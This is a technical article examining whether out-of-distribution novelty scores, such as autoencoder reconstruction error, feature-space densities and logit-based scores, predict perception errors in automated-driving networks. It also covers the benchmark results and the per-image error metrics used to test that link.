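# Do out-of-distribution scores predict perception errors in automated driving?

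## The assumption that unfamiliar inputs cause perception errors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score, or novelty score, is a number that rises as an input to a neural network looks less like the network's training data. In automated driving, the input is usually a camera image, and the network is a perception network, which turns the image into a description of the road and its users. Engineers use novelty scores as safety monitors for perception networks. They treat a high score during driving as a warning that the description may be wrong, so that the car can slow down or hand control to a person. This practice assumes that perception networks make errors mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

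### What a perception network outputs, and what counts as an error

A car approaches a junction in a town on a dry afternoon. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb, a cyclist is riding ahead, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the van. The car's front camera turns the scene into a grid of coloured pixels, which two common kinds of network can process.

An object detector outputs a list of rectangular boxes, each with a position and size in the image, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. A correct list for this junction has one box around the van, one around the cyclist and one around the visible part of the pedestrian.

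A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, building or person, to every pixel in an image. Its developers fix the list of classes before training. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts et al., 2016) presents a collection of street images that many later studies use. It defines 30 classes and keeps 19 for evaluation, excluding the rare ones. A network trained on those 19 classes assigns one of them to each pixel, whatever the pixel shows.

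Testers find a detector's errors by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, counts a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. It sorts errors into six types.

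| Error | Rule | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | A well-placed box on the cyclist has the class "car" |
| Wrong box | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "van" box covers only the rear doors |
| Wrong class and wrong box | Another class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "car" box covers half of the cyclist |
| Duplicate | Right class and good fit, but a box with higher confidence already matches the object | Two boxes on one van |
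| False object | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | A "pedestrian" box on a litter bin |
| Missed object | No detection of the object, not even one with the wrong class or a badly placed box | No box on the pedestrian behind the van |

The thresholds strongly affect which detections count as errors. Suppose the cyclist's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection counts as correct. If the detector's box is 50 pixels too far left, they share 10,000 of 30,000 pixels, and the IoU of 0.33 makes the detection an error. Yet either box might be adequate for a planner that only needs a signal that a cyclist is ahead.

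In segmentation, an error is a pixel whose class differs from the annotator's, and some errors matter more than others. A strip of wrong pixels along the edge of a building does not affect driving, but the same number of pixels can cover a whole child farther down the road. The standard summary measures, mean IoU for segmentation and mean average precision for detection, each combine minor and serious errors into one number.

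### Training data and distribution shift

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs match the annotators' labels on a large set of images. The training distribution is the idealised source of those images, and the way they were collected determines how common each kind of scene is in it. Cordts and colleagues recorded the Cityscapes images from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, most of them German, in spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. For a network trained on Cityscapes, a dry street in a German town is in-distribution and a blizzard is out-of-distribution.

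Developers often assume that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. A car on public roads will eventually violate this assumption in one of two ways.

Under covariate shift, the scenes look different but the object classes stay the same. Fog, a blurred lens, or using a network at night when it was trained on daytime images can cause it. The distribution of images *p*(*x*) changes, but *p*(*y*|*x*), the rule that links an image *x* to its correct label *y*, does not, so the correct label for a cyclist in fog is still "cyclist".

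In semantic shift, an object appears that belongs to none of the training classes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a system trained on urban scenes. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) adds that covariate shift alters the whole image, whereas a new object usually alters one patch of an otherwise familiar scene. A single out-of-distribution score for the whole image may therefore change little when the kangaroo takes up only a small part of it.

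Novelty in this sense depends on the dataset an image is compared with, and is not necessarily related to danger or difficulty. Schmidt and colleagues point out that fog stops being novel once developers add foggy images to the training set. They also mention an earlier catalogue of difficult driving situations that lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although the automated systems of BMW and Daimler drive only in traffic jams.

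No natural boundary separates familiar inputs from novel ones, so testers have to choose one. Haze, for example, thickens gradually into fog. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with images brightened in steps, where no single step clearly takes the image out of the training distribution. Researchers also use the terms differently. *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal) distinguishes four types of data that researchers call "out-of-distribution". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic shift" for a known class in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck, and "novelty" for an unknown class.

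### Why a network can fail on unfamiliar images

A network cannot correctly classify an object of an unknown class because its outputs are limited to a fixed list of classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a vehicle whose network was trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for dogs. The network may still classify every other pixel in the image correctly.

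*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) offers a reason why a network can fail under covariate shift even when the right answer is among its possible outputs. Training rewards any rule that gives the right labels on the training images, including rules that nobody intended. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a network that relies on grass to identify cows fails on a cow on a beach. In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

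Ordinary test images cannot reveal that a detector relies on a misleading cue, because they contain the same cue as the training images. For example, a car detector might learn to rely on the dark shadow beneath a vehicle, pass every test on sunny streets, and then miss cars at dusk.

The same account also limits when the assumption holds. Unfamiliar inputs cause errors when they remove or alter a cue the network depends on. A city with unfamiliar shopfronts may leave all the cues for cars and cyclists intact, in which case the network's output is correct despite a high novelty score.

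### Why engineers measure novelty

Nobody can measure perception errors directly on the road, because labelling the images takes too long. Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half to annotate and check each finely labelled image, and their camera recorded 17 images a second. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) contrasts perception monitoring with conventional software monitoring, where a program can often read the true state of the system and check it. A perception monitor has no access to the true state, so it has to use indirect methods, such as comparing the camera with another sensor, testing the output against physical laws, looking for objects that vanish from one image to the next, or examining the network's internal activity. It also has to be quick. In an example from Cheng and colleagues,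 a system that processes ten images a second stops detecting an object ahead. The car keeps moving until the monitor reacts, and after a long enough delay even full braking will not prevent a collision.

Unlike perception error, novelty can be measured while the car is driving. A basic novelty score needs the current image and a summary of the training images, which the developers already have. It doesn't need a collection of past failures, which is an advantage when the most important failures are ones nobody foresaw. Guérin and colleagues state the rationale for using such a score, which is that a network should perform well on data similar to its training set but not on other data.

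Cheng and colleagues list incorrect outputs and "strange" inputs as separate perception problems. A strange input does not resemble what the system's designers expected, and a novelty score measures this strangeness. By contrast, the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines "out-of-distribution errors" as errors that arise when training and test data differ in distribution, so the definition includes the cause.

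### Four cases

An image can be familiar or novel, and the network can be right or wrong about it, which gives four combinations. Suppose the car at the junction has a detector trained on Cityscapes.

In the ordinary case, the input is familiar and the detector is right. It finds the van, the cyclist and the pedestrian, the out-of-distribution score is low, and the monitor correctly raises no alarm.

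A detector can also fail on familiar inputs. For example, a parked van may hide most of a pedestrian, and the detector outputs no box for the part that shows. If the training set has many parked vans and half-hidden people, the image isn't unusual and its out-of-distribution score stays low. Hodge and colleagues place errors of this sort in gaps inside the region that a model covers. Their example is a traffic sign that the network failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training.

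An input can be unfamiliar and still be perceived correctly. For example, a detector trained on Cityscapes, which has no heavy snow, might encounter a street after the first light snowfall. The white street differs from the training images, so the out-of-distribution score is high, but vehicles and people stand out against the snow and the detector finds them all. Braking in response to the score would be unnecessary.

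Novel and wrong is the case for which engineers build the monitor: dense fog, a high score, and a cyclist whom the detector misses.

For a novelty score to predict errors, most errors must occur on novel images. If many occur on familiar images, the monitor will miss them. There must also be few novel images that the network gets right, or most warnings will be false. Guérin and colleagues base their criticism of OOD monitors on these two mismatches between novelty and error.

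To sort images into the four cases, testers must set a limit between familiar and novel images, and a limit on error above which they label an image a failure. The second limit allows for some error because a finely labelled Cityscapes image contains on average 7 people and nearly 12 vehicles, and a network will seldom get every one of them exactly right. If testers move either limit, images change from one case to another even though the network and the score stay the same.

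### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for novelty monitors tend to run together three claims.

The recognition claim is that the score separates unfamiliar data from familiar data. To test it, researchers mix images from the training source with unfamiliar ones, such as foggy scenes, and check whether the unfamiliar ones score higher. The test doesn't measure the network's errors, so the score could separate the two sets perfectly even if the network made none.

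The claim about averages is that a perception network is less accurate on unfamiliar datasets. Researchers can test this without a novelty score by comparing the network's accuracy on a clear-weather dataset with its accuracy on a foggy one.

The single-image claim is that the images with high scores are the ones the network gets wrong. A monitor in a car depends on this claim, and only comparing scores with errors image by image can support it.

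An invented example shows how the first two can hold without the third. A car records 10,000 images, 500 of them in fog. The score is high for every foggy image and low for every clear one. The network fails on 20% of the foggy images and 4% of the clear ones.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, low score | 9,120 | 380 |
| Fog, high score | 400 | 100 |

The score separates foggy images from clear ones perfectly, and the network fails five times as often in fog as in clear weather. Yet the warnings cover only 100 of the 480 failures, about a fifth, and four out of five warnings are false. If half of the 10,000 images were foggy, as a researcher might arrange in a test set, the same network would fail on 1,000 foggy images and 200 clear ones. The same score would then cover 83% of the failures, solely because the mix of images had changed.

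This score gives every foggy image the same high value, so it cannot distinguish the 100 failures from the 400 successes. A real score might do better, for instance by rising as the fog thickens and hides more of the road, but this would have to be measured. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) describe their study's novelty score as "not a failure probability". They add that a novelty score may miss patterns that are associated with failure but common in the data.

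In the abstract of *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) state both that their method identifies OOD inputs and that it detects inputs likely to cause errors. They test the second claim separately by filtering out the images their method rates as most unfamiliar and measuring segmentation performance on the rest. According to Guérin and colleagues, many papers on monitoring report how well a method recognises OOD data, which does not test whether a single image's OOD score predicts an error on that image.

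## Computing a novelty score for a driving image

To compute a novelty score, developers summarise the training images before the car drives, and the monitor then compares each camera image with that summary. Methods differ in how they do both steps. Reconstruction methods compare pixels, while feature-space methods compare the outputs of a general-purpose vision network. Both give input-level scores, which do not use the outputs of the monitored model (the perception network whose errors the monitor is meant to predict). Model-based scores are computed from the monitored model's features, class scores or gradients.

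### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder compresses the image into a much smaller set of numbers, called the bottleneck, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder on the same Cityscapes images as the segmentation network they wanted to monitor. The encoder halves the image's height and width four times and outputs eight numbers at each remaining position. This reduces a colour image of 512 by 1,024 pixels from about 1.57 million numbers to 16,384. The decoder can fill in the lost detail only from regularities in the training images, such as the usual texture of a road. Training needs no labels, because the correct output is the input.

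For a new image, the monitor runs the autoencoder and measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Löhdefink and colleagues use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the largest possible pixel value in one colour channel, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences over all pixels and channels. Suppose an image had only four values, 100, 120, 200 and 50, and the autoencoder returned 110, 115, 190 and 55. The differences are 10, 5, 10 and 5, so the MSE is 62.5 and the PSNR is 30.2 dB. With differences of 30, 20, 30 and 20, the MSE would be 650 and the PSNR 20.0 dB. A familiar image should have a high PSNR, so the novelty score is the negative of the PSNR.

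These two values are close to the averages that Löhdefink and colleagues measured on real images. Their autoencoder averaged 29.55 dB on the Cityscapes training images and 28.24 dB on the validation images, which come from the same source but weren't used in training. It averaged 21.26 dB on the validation images of Berkeley DeepDrive, a dataset from the United States, and 20.13 dB, the lowest average, on KITTI, a dataset from a single German city and its surroundings. The camera and the image format probably account for part of the gap between KITTI and Cityscapes. If the score mainly reflected how streets differ between countries, KITTI should have scored closer to Cityscapes than the American images did.

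A second autoencoder, trained on Berkeley DeepDrive, averaged a PSNR of 25.37 dB on validation images from that dataset and 25.13 dB on those from Cityscapes. Cityscapes images are therefore barely novel to this autoencoder, although Berkeley images are very novel to the one trained on Cityscapes. Because a PSNR of 25 dB is normal for the Berkeley autoencoder but low for the Cityscapes one, developers can't reuse one autoencoder's warning threshold for another.

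Löhdefink and colleagues consider a single image a poor basis for judging a shift, since any drive will include a few odd ones. They therefore compare a batch of images with the training set, using the earth mover's distance between their histograms of PSNR values. This distance is the smallest average change in PSNR per image that would turn one histogram into the other. If half the images lost 2 dB and the others stayed the same, the distance would be 1 dB. The distance from the training set was 1.31 dB for the Cityscapes validation set and 9.41 dB for KITTI. They propose a limit of twice the validation distance, here 2.62 dB. A batch score can show that a car has entered unfamiliar conditions, but not which images are unusual.

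Autoencoders are also known to sometimes rebuild unfamiliar images very well, which is a weakness of reconstruction. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) demonstrates this on handwritten digits. Each autoencoder was trained on one digit, and the test was whether the other digits had higher reconstruction errors. The results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For all possible warning thresholds, this curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that trigger a warning against the share of familiar images that do. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

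For autoencoders trained on the digit 2, the AUROC of the reconstruction error was 0.90 with 4 numbers in the bottleneck, 0.74 with 32 and 0.65 with 798, which is roughly the size of the input. A large bottleneck lets the network copy any image. Even with a small one, some combinations of values that never occurred in training may still decode into a good copy of an unfamiliar digit.

The proposed remedy is to measure, in addition, how far the bottleneck values *z* lie from those of the training images, using the Mahalanobis distance:

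*D*(*z*) = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

The vector μ is the mean of the training values, and the covariance matrix *C* describes how much each value varies and which values vary together. Suppose one value has a standard deviation of 1 across the training images and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 10. A deviation of 3 in the first gives a distance of 3, while a deviation of 10 in the second gives a distance of 1. The combined score is the sum of the reconstruction error and the Mahalanobis distance, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out familiar images. Using the combined score raised the AUROC in most cases. For the digit 2 and a bottleneck of 32, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.93, but for the digit 5 and a bottleneck of 2, it fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

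*Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) tested whether autoencoders could detect vehicles as anomalies in simulated highway views, which are somewhat closer to driving than digits on a blank background. The best autoencoders reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.993 on two datasets, but performance varied a good deal across the 27 experiments. The paper also found a strong colour bias that limits where the method can be used.

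### Similarity and density in feature space

A monitor can compare images by their feature vectors instead of their pixels. A feature vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a vision network computes from an image. Two photographs of the same street may have similar feature vectors even if they differ at almost every pixel.

Keser and colleagues take their features from vision foundation models, large networks that other groups trained on broad collections of images. One is CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. Another is Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. Keser and colleagues use only the part of each network that processes images, and they keep its parameters fixed. The developers run the monitored model's training images through this part once and fit a summary to the resulting vectors.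 For a new image, the monitor computes the vector *f* and compares it with that summary.

**Mean cosine similarity** is the simplest comparison. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*f*, *g*) = (*f* · *g*) / (‖*f*‖ ‖*g*‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way give 1, and vectors at right angles give 0. Keser and colleagues average the similarity between the new image and every training image, which requires storing all the training vectors and going through them for each camera image. Storing only the mean training vector and computing one similarity takes less memory and computation. If all the training vectors have the same length, the two methods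 rank new images identically, because one score is a constant multiple of the other.

A single average direction describes the training images only crudely when they form distinct groups, such as narrow streets and wide avenues. An image halfway between the groups would get a low novelty score even though no training image resembles it.

**A Gaussian mixture** can represent such groups. It describes the training vectors as *k* overlapping clusters, and the density at a point *f* is the weighted sum of the clusters' densities there:

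*p*(*f*) = π₁ *N*(*f*; μ₁, *C*₁) + … + πₖ *N*(*f*; μₖ, *C*ₖ)

Each *N* is a normal distribution with centre μ and covariance matrix *C*, and the weights π add up to 1. Expectation-maximisation, an iterative procedure, finds the weights, centres and covariances that best fit the training vectors. The monitor stores them and computes log *p*(*f*) for each new image. A low value means the image is unfamiliar. Adding clusters always improves the fit to the training data, so Keser and colleagues choose *k* with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. The penalty matters because a cluster in 768 dimensions has about 296,000 parameters, while the Cityscapes training set has only 2,975 images.

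**A normalizing flow** also estimates a density, but without assuming that the data form bell-shaped clusters. It is a network *g* that learns to transform the training vectors until they follow a standard normal distribution, whose density is easy to calculate. The transformation has to be invertible, so that no two feature vectors end up at the same point. The density of the original vector is then

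log *p*(*f*) = log *N*(*g*(*f*); 0, *I*) + log |det *J*|

*I* is the identity matrix, which gives every dimension a variance of 1. *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and its determinant corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *f*.

Suppose the feature *f* is one-dimensional and its training values cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The flow should then learn *g*(*f*) = (*f* − 5)/0.1, which stretches distances tenfold. A new image with *f* = 5.1 maps to 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Multiplying by the stretch factor of 10 gives the image a density of 2.42. An image with *f* = 5.5 maps to 5, and the same calculation gives a density of about 0.000015. The two features differ by only 0.4, but the second image's density is over 100,000 times lower.

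Real flows build the transformation from simple layers. In the design that Keser and colleagues use, each layer splits its input into halves *x*₁ and *x*₂, leaves *x*₁ unchanged, and replaces *x*₂ with *x*₂ · exp(*s*(*x*₁)) + *t*(*x*₁), where *s* and *t* are small neural networks. The layer is easy to undo because *s* and *t* can be recomputed from the unchanged *x*₁, and the logarithm of its Jacobian determinant is the sum of the outputs of *s*. Training adjusts *s* and *t* to give the training vectors high densities.

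On a data-centre graphics card, the larger Grounding DINO encoder computed features for about 16 full-resolution Cityscapes images a second, and the smallest CLIP network for about 64. The Cityscapes camera records 17 images a second, so the larger encoder would fall slightly behind unless it skipped images or processed them at a lower resolution, as Keser and colleagues suggest.

### Scores from the monitored model itself

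For each pixel, a segmentation network computes a number called a logit for every class and assigns the pixel to the class with the highest logit. Several model-based scores use these logits, on the theory that an unfamiliar input produces logits that are lower or closer together. The table shows these scores for two pixels, using an invented network with the classes road, building and person.

| Novelty score | Formula | Logits 10, 2, 1 | Logits 4, 3, 3 |
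|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | minus the largest logit | −10 | −4 |
| Energy | −log(sum of exp(logit) over the classes) | −10.00 | −4.55 |
| Entropy | −sum of *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each class | 0.004 | 0.98 |

All three are higher for the second pixel. Energy and maximum logit are nearly equal when one class dominates but differ when several classes have similar logits. To score a whole image, the tester must also combine the values of all its pixels, for example by averaging them.

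Other model-based scores use the features in the network's inner layers. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new image's features to the closest stored features from the training images, or to the *k*-th closest, so that one odd training image doesn't determine the score. The Mahalanobis distance can be computed on these features in the same way as on those in an autoencoder's bottleneck. With a classifier, developers usually compute a separate mean for each class and use the distance to the nearest mean.

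Model-based scores require access to the monitored model's internals, which a carmaker may not have if it buys its perception software from a supplier. Developers also have to recompute any stored features after retraining the model. The advantage of these scores is that they can reflect how the model processes the image. If haze alters the pixels but leaves the model's features and class scores unchanged, a model-based score stays low, while an input-level score might rise. Unlike input-level scores, however, model-based scores can fail because the model is confidently wrong. If a network gives the pixels of a kangaroo a very high logit for "person", its maximum-logit and energy scores will mark the animal as familiar.

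### How well the scores recognise unfamiliar driving images

Keser and colleagues compared scores from all of these families except reconstruction error. For most tests, they fitted the monitor to the Cityscapes training images, used the Cityscapes validation images as familiar data, and took the unfamiliar images from other datasets. Lost and Found contains images of real German streets with small hazards on the road, such as lost cargo. In Bravo-Synobj, a generative model has added new objects to Cityscapes images. Other sets add artificial fog or rain to Cityscapes. The table gives the AUROC of selected scores. The first four come from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients, which determine how far a training step would change each parameter. SwinB and ResNet-50 are network designs, and ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs.

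| Score | Lost and Found | Painted objects | Thick synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Maximum logit | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet SwinB, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
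| Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grounding DINO with a flow gave the best results overall, but Keser and colleagues identified it by comparing combinations of 19 networks and five ways of summarising their features on the same datasets that appear in the table. A developer who had to choose a combination before seeing the unfamiliar data might have picked a weaker one.

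The energy score did no better than guessing, while maximum logit reached 0.63 in fog. This gap is odd because the two scores should behave alike wherever one class dominates. It may come from how the per-pixel scores were combined into one score per image, so the low figures are weak evidence against logit-based scores in general.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a monitor in a car has to use one. Keser and colleagues therefore also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. "Positive" here means familiar, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to pass 95% of familiar ones. A lower value is better. Of the 500 Cityscapes validation images, 475 pass at this threshold and 25 trigger false warnings.

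A monitor can score well on AUROC and still score poorly on FPR95. The largest CLIP network with a Gaussian mixture had an AUROC of 0.94 on the painted objects, but its FPR95 was 0.53, so at that threshold it would miss more than half of the images with a painted object.

For Grounding DINO SwinB with a flow, FPR95 was 0.16 on Lost and Found and 0 on synthetic rain. On ACDC, a dataset of real driving in fog, rain, snow and darkness, it was 0.35 in rain but only 0.08 in fog, 0.04 in snow and 0.02 at night. The synthetic rain images show drops on the lens, which distort the whole view, whereas the ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped.

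The ACDC figures should be read separately because the monitor's familiar images were different. According to the appendix of the longer version of the paper, the monitor for these tests was fitted to ACDC's own clear-weather images, which show the same places as the bad-weather ones. The shorter conference version by Keser and colleagues describes the Cityscapes set-up for ACDC too, but the longer version lists the two set-ups side by side. If the longer version is right, the monitor had to detect the change in weather and could not rely on a change of city. In the Indian Driving Dataset, by contrast, the city, the traffic and the recording all differ from Cityscapes. FPR95 was 0 on that dataset, and several much weaker feature extractors also reached 0.

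Lost and Found may be easier than it looks for the same reason. Its streets and weather resemble those of Cityscapes, but it was recorded separately, so a score could respond to differences between the recordings instead of the object on the road. Comparing Lost and Found images with and without a hazard would rule this out.

These figures support only the recognition claim. The correct answer for each image is the dataset it came from, so AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on whether the segmentation network labelled the image correctly.

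### What the scores respond to

PSNR depends on anything that makes pixels hard to reconstruct, including fine texture, unusual colours, lighting and camera noise. It may even be higher for an unusual image than for an ordinary one. Thick fog removes detail and leaves a smooth grey image that is easy to compress, so an autoencoder could reconstruct a foggy scene better than a clear view of a tree-lined street.

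How well a feature-space score works depends heavily on what its feature extractor learned. SwinB trained on ImageNet was nearly as good as the Grounding DINO version at recognising synthetic rain, with FPR95 values of 0.05 and 0.02 respectively. It was much worse at recognising painted objects, with an FPR95 of 0.53 against 0.02. Keser and colleagues conclude that ImageNet features suffice for detecting changes in weather, and that broader training helps with new objects. DINOv2, another foundation model, was poor at recognising light fog, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.66, even though its training data included Cityscapes and ACDC. One possible reason is that its features change little when only the appearance of a scene changes, which is useful for perception but makes such changes harder for a novelty monitor to detect.

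Autoencoders were even worse feature extractors. When Keser and colleagues applied the same density methods to the bottleneck values of autoencoders trained on Cityscapes, AUROC on synthetic rain was between 0.52 and 0.63.

The method used to turn features into a score matters as much as the features themselves. With identical Grounding DINO SwinB features, AUROC on painted objects was 0.60 for average cosine similarity, 0.76 for a Gaussian mixture and 0.99 for a normalizing flow. The features evidently contained information about the objects that average cosine similarity missed.

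Among the model-based scores, GradNorm detected fog and rain across the whole image almost perfectly but did slightly worse than guessing on painted objects. Mosin and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect an unknown object only from local detail in the image.

A rough calculation shows that a small unfamiliar object has little effect on an image's PSNR. A familiar image of 512 by 1,024 pixels with a PSNR of 29.55 dB, the Cityscapes training average, has an MSE of 72. If an unfamiliar box 40 pixels wide and 40 tall is added to the road, and the autoencoder rebuilds it badly, with a typical error of 50 brightness levels, the MSE rises to about 80 and the PSNR falls by 0.4 dB. That is less than a third of the 1.31 dB gap between the training and validation averages. The box covers 0.3% of the image. It would have to cover about 1%, a square of roughly 74 by 74 pixels, to lower the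 PSNR by 1.31 dB, to the score of an average validation image.

There is no such simple formula for feature-space scores, because a small object can have a large influence on a network's features. Dividing images into smaller patches seems to help. Keser and colleagues found that a version of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Lost and Found with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and 0.84 with patches of 16 by 16. They report results by dataset, not by object size, so their figures do not give a minimum size either. The best monitor still classified 16% of the Lost and Found images as familiar.

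## Measuring errors and their link to the score

Testing whether a novelty score predicts errors requires an error value for every image and a statistic that compares the errors with the scores. There are several options for each, and the choice can make the same score on the same network look useful or useless.

### Mean IoU and mean average precision

In segmentation, the IoU of a class compares the pixels to which the network gives that class with the pixels to which the annotators give it:

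IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The true positives, TP, are pixels in both sets. The false positives, FP, are only in the network's set, and the false negatives, FN, are only in the annotators' set. Mean IoU is the average over the *C* classes:

mIoU = (IoU₁ + … + IoU_C) / *C*

The standard version of IoU adds up the pixel counts over the whole dataset before dividing. This favours large objects, as Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*. Suppose one image shows a group of people who cover 10,000 pixels, and the network gets 9,500 of them right. A second image shows a distant child who covers 200 pixels, and the network misses all of them. With no false positives, the IoU for "person" is 9,500/10,200, or 0.93, although on the second image alone it is 0.

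For object detection, the usual measure is mean average precision (mAP). Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, describe how testers compute it. After matching boxes to true objects by class and IoU, testers count the matched boxes as true positives, the unmatched boxes as false positives and the unmatched objects as false negatives. Two ratios follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

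Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector found. Testers then lower the confidence a box needs in order to count. Each step admits more boxes, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls. The average precision (AP) of a class is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*, and mAP is the mean over the *C* classes:

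AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*  mAP = (AP₁ + … + AP_C) / *C*

In practice, *p*(*r*) is the highest precision at any recall of at least *r*. According to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark samples the curve at 11 recall values and requires an IoU of 0.5, while COCO samples it at 101 values and averages over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

### Why both measures are unstable on one image

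Few images contain every class, so testers have to decide how to score the missing ones. Suppose an image contains only road, building, sky and car, and the network reaches an IoU of 0.90 on each. It also labels one pixel "person", although nobody is in the scene. The person class has one false positive and no true positives, so its IoU is 0. If the tester includes that class, the image's mean IoU falls from 0.90 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues avoid this by leaving out every class that is absent from the annotation. Under their rule, however, a large false pedestrian on an empty road lowers the mean IoU only through the road pixels it replaces.

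Average precision (AP) has a similar problem when an image contains few objects. If there is a single pedestrian and the detector finds it, AP depends only on how many false boxes have higher confidence than the correct one. AP is 1 if there are no such boxes, 1/2 if there is one and 1/3 if there are two. If the detector misses the pedestrian, AP is 0. Ten false pedestrians with slightly lower confidence than the correct box would leave AP at 1.

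If an image contains no pedestrians, recall is zero divided by zero, so AP is undefined however many false pedestrians the detector outputs. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a catalogue of pitfalls from medical imaging, lists such undefined values among the problems of averaging over images. Testers often drop the affected images. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) studied only the class "car" and excluded images without cars, which also excluded any false car detections in those images.

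Averaging over classes can hide a missed object as well. If a detector finds both pedestrians in an image and nine of its ten vehicles, with no false boxes, the two APs are 1 and 0.9 and the mAP is 0.95. Keser and Knoll (2026) reject mAP as a basis for failure labels for this reason in *LFA*, their study of monitors for object detectors. Advani and colleagues object that a single-image AP combines missed objects, false objects, confidence ranking and geometric accuracy, so it doesn't show how severe an error is.

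### Error measures for a single image

For segmentation, the simplest replacement is the pixel error rate, the share of annotated pixels with the wrong class. It is defined for every annotated image, and one stray pixel barely changes it. However, road, buildings and sky make up most of the pixels, so missing the 200-pixel child in an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels adds only 0.04 percentage points. Testers can restrict the rate to pixels that show people and vehicles, but then it is undefined for images with neither.

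For detection, testers can use recall at a fixed confidence threshold or count missed objects. Recall treats all objects as equally important, so Rønnestad and colleagues examined two measures that account for how much each object matters. The Object Criticality Model weights each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course with the car, and the time left before a collision. Planning KL-divergence compares the path a planner computes from the true objects with the path it computes from the detected ones. Rønnestad and colleagues concluded that each measure indicates safety from a different perspective and testers should use both.

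Keser and Knoll use a stricter failure label, which marks an image as an error if the detector misses even one annotated object. Averaging therefore can't hide a missed pedestrian, but the label depends heavily on the number of objects in the scene. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it fails on 10% of images with two objects and 64% of images with twenty. A novelty score that merely rises with the number of objects would then seem to predict errors. The label also ignores detections of objects that aren't there.

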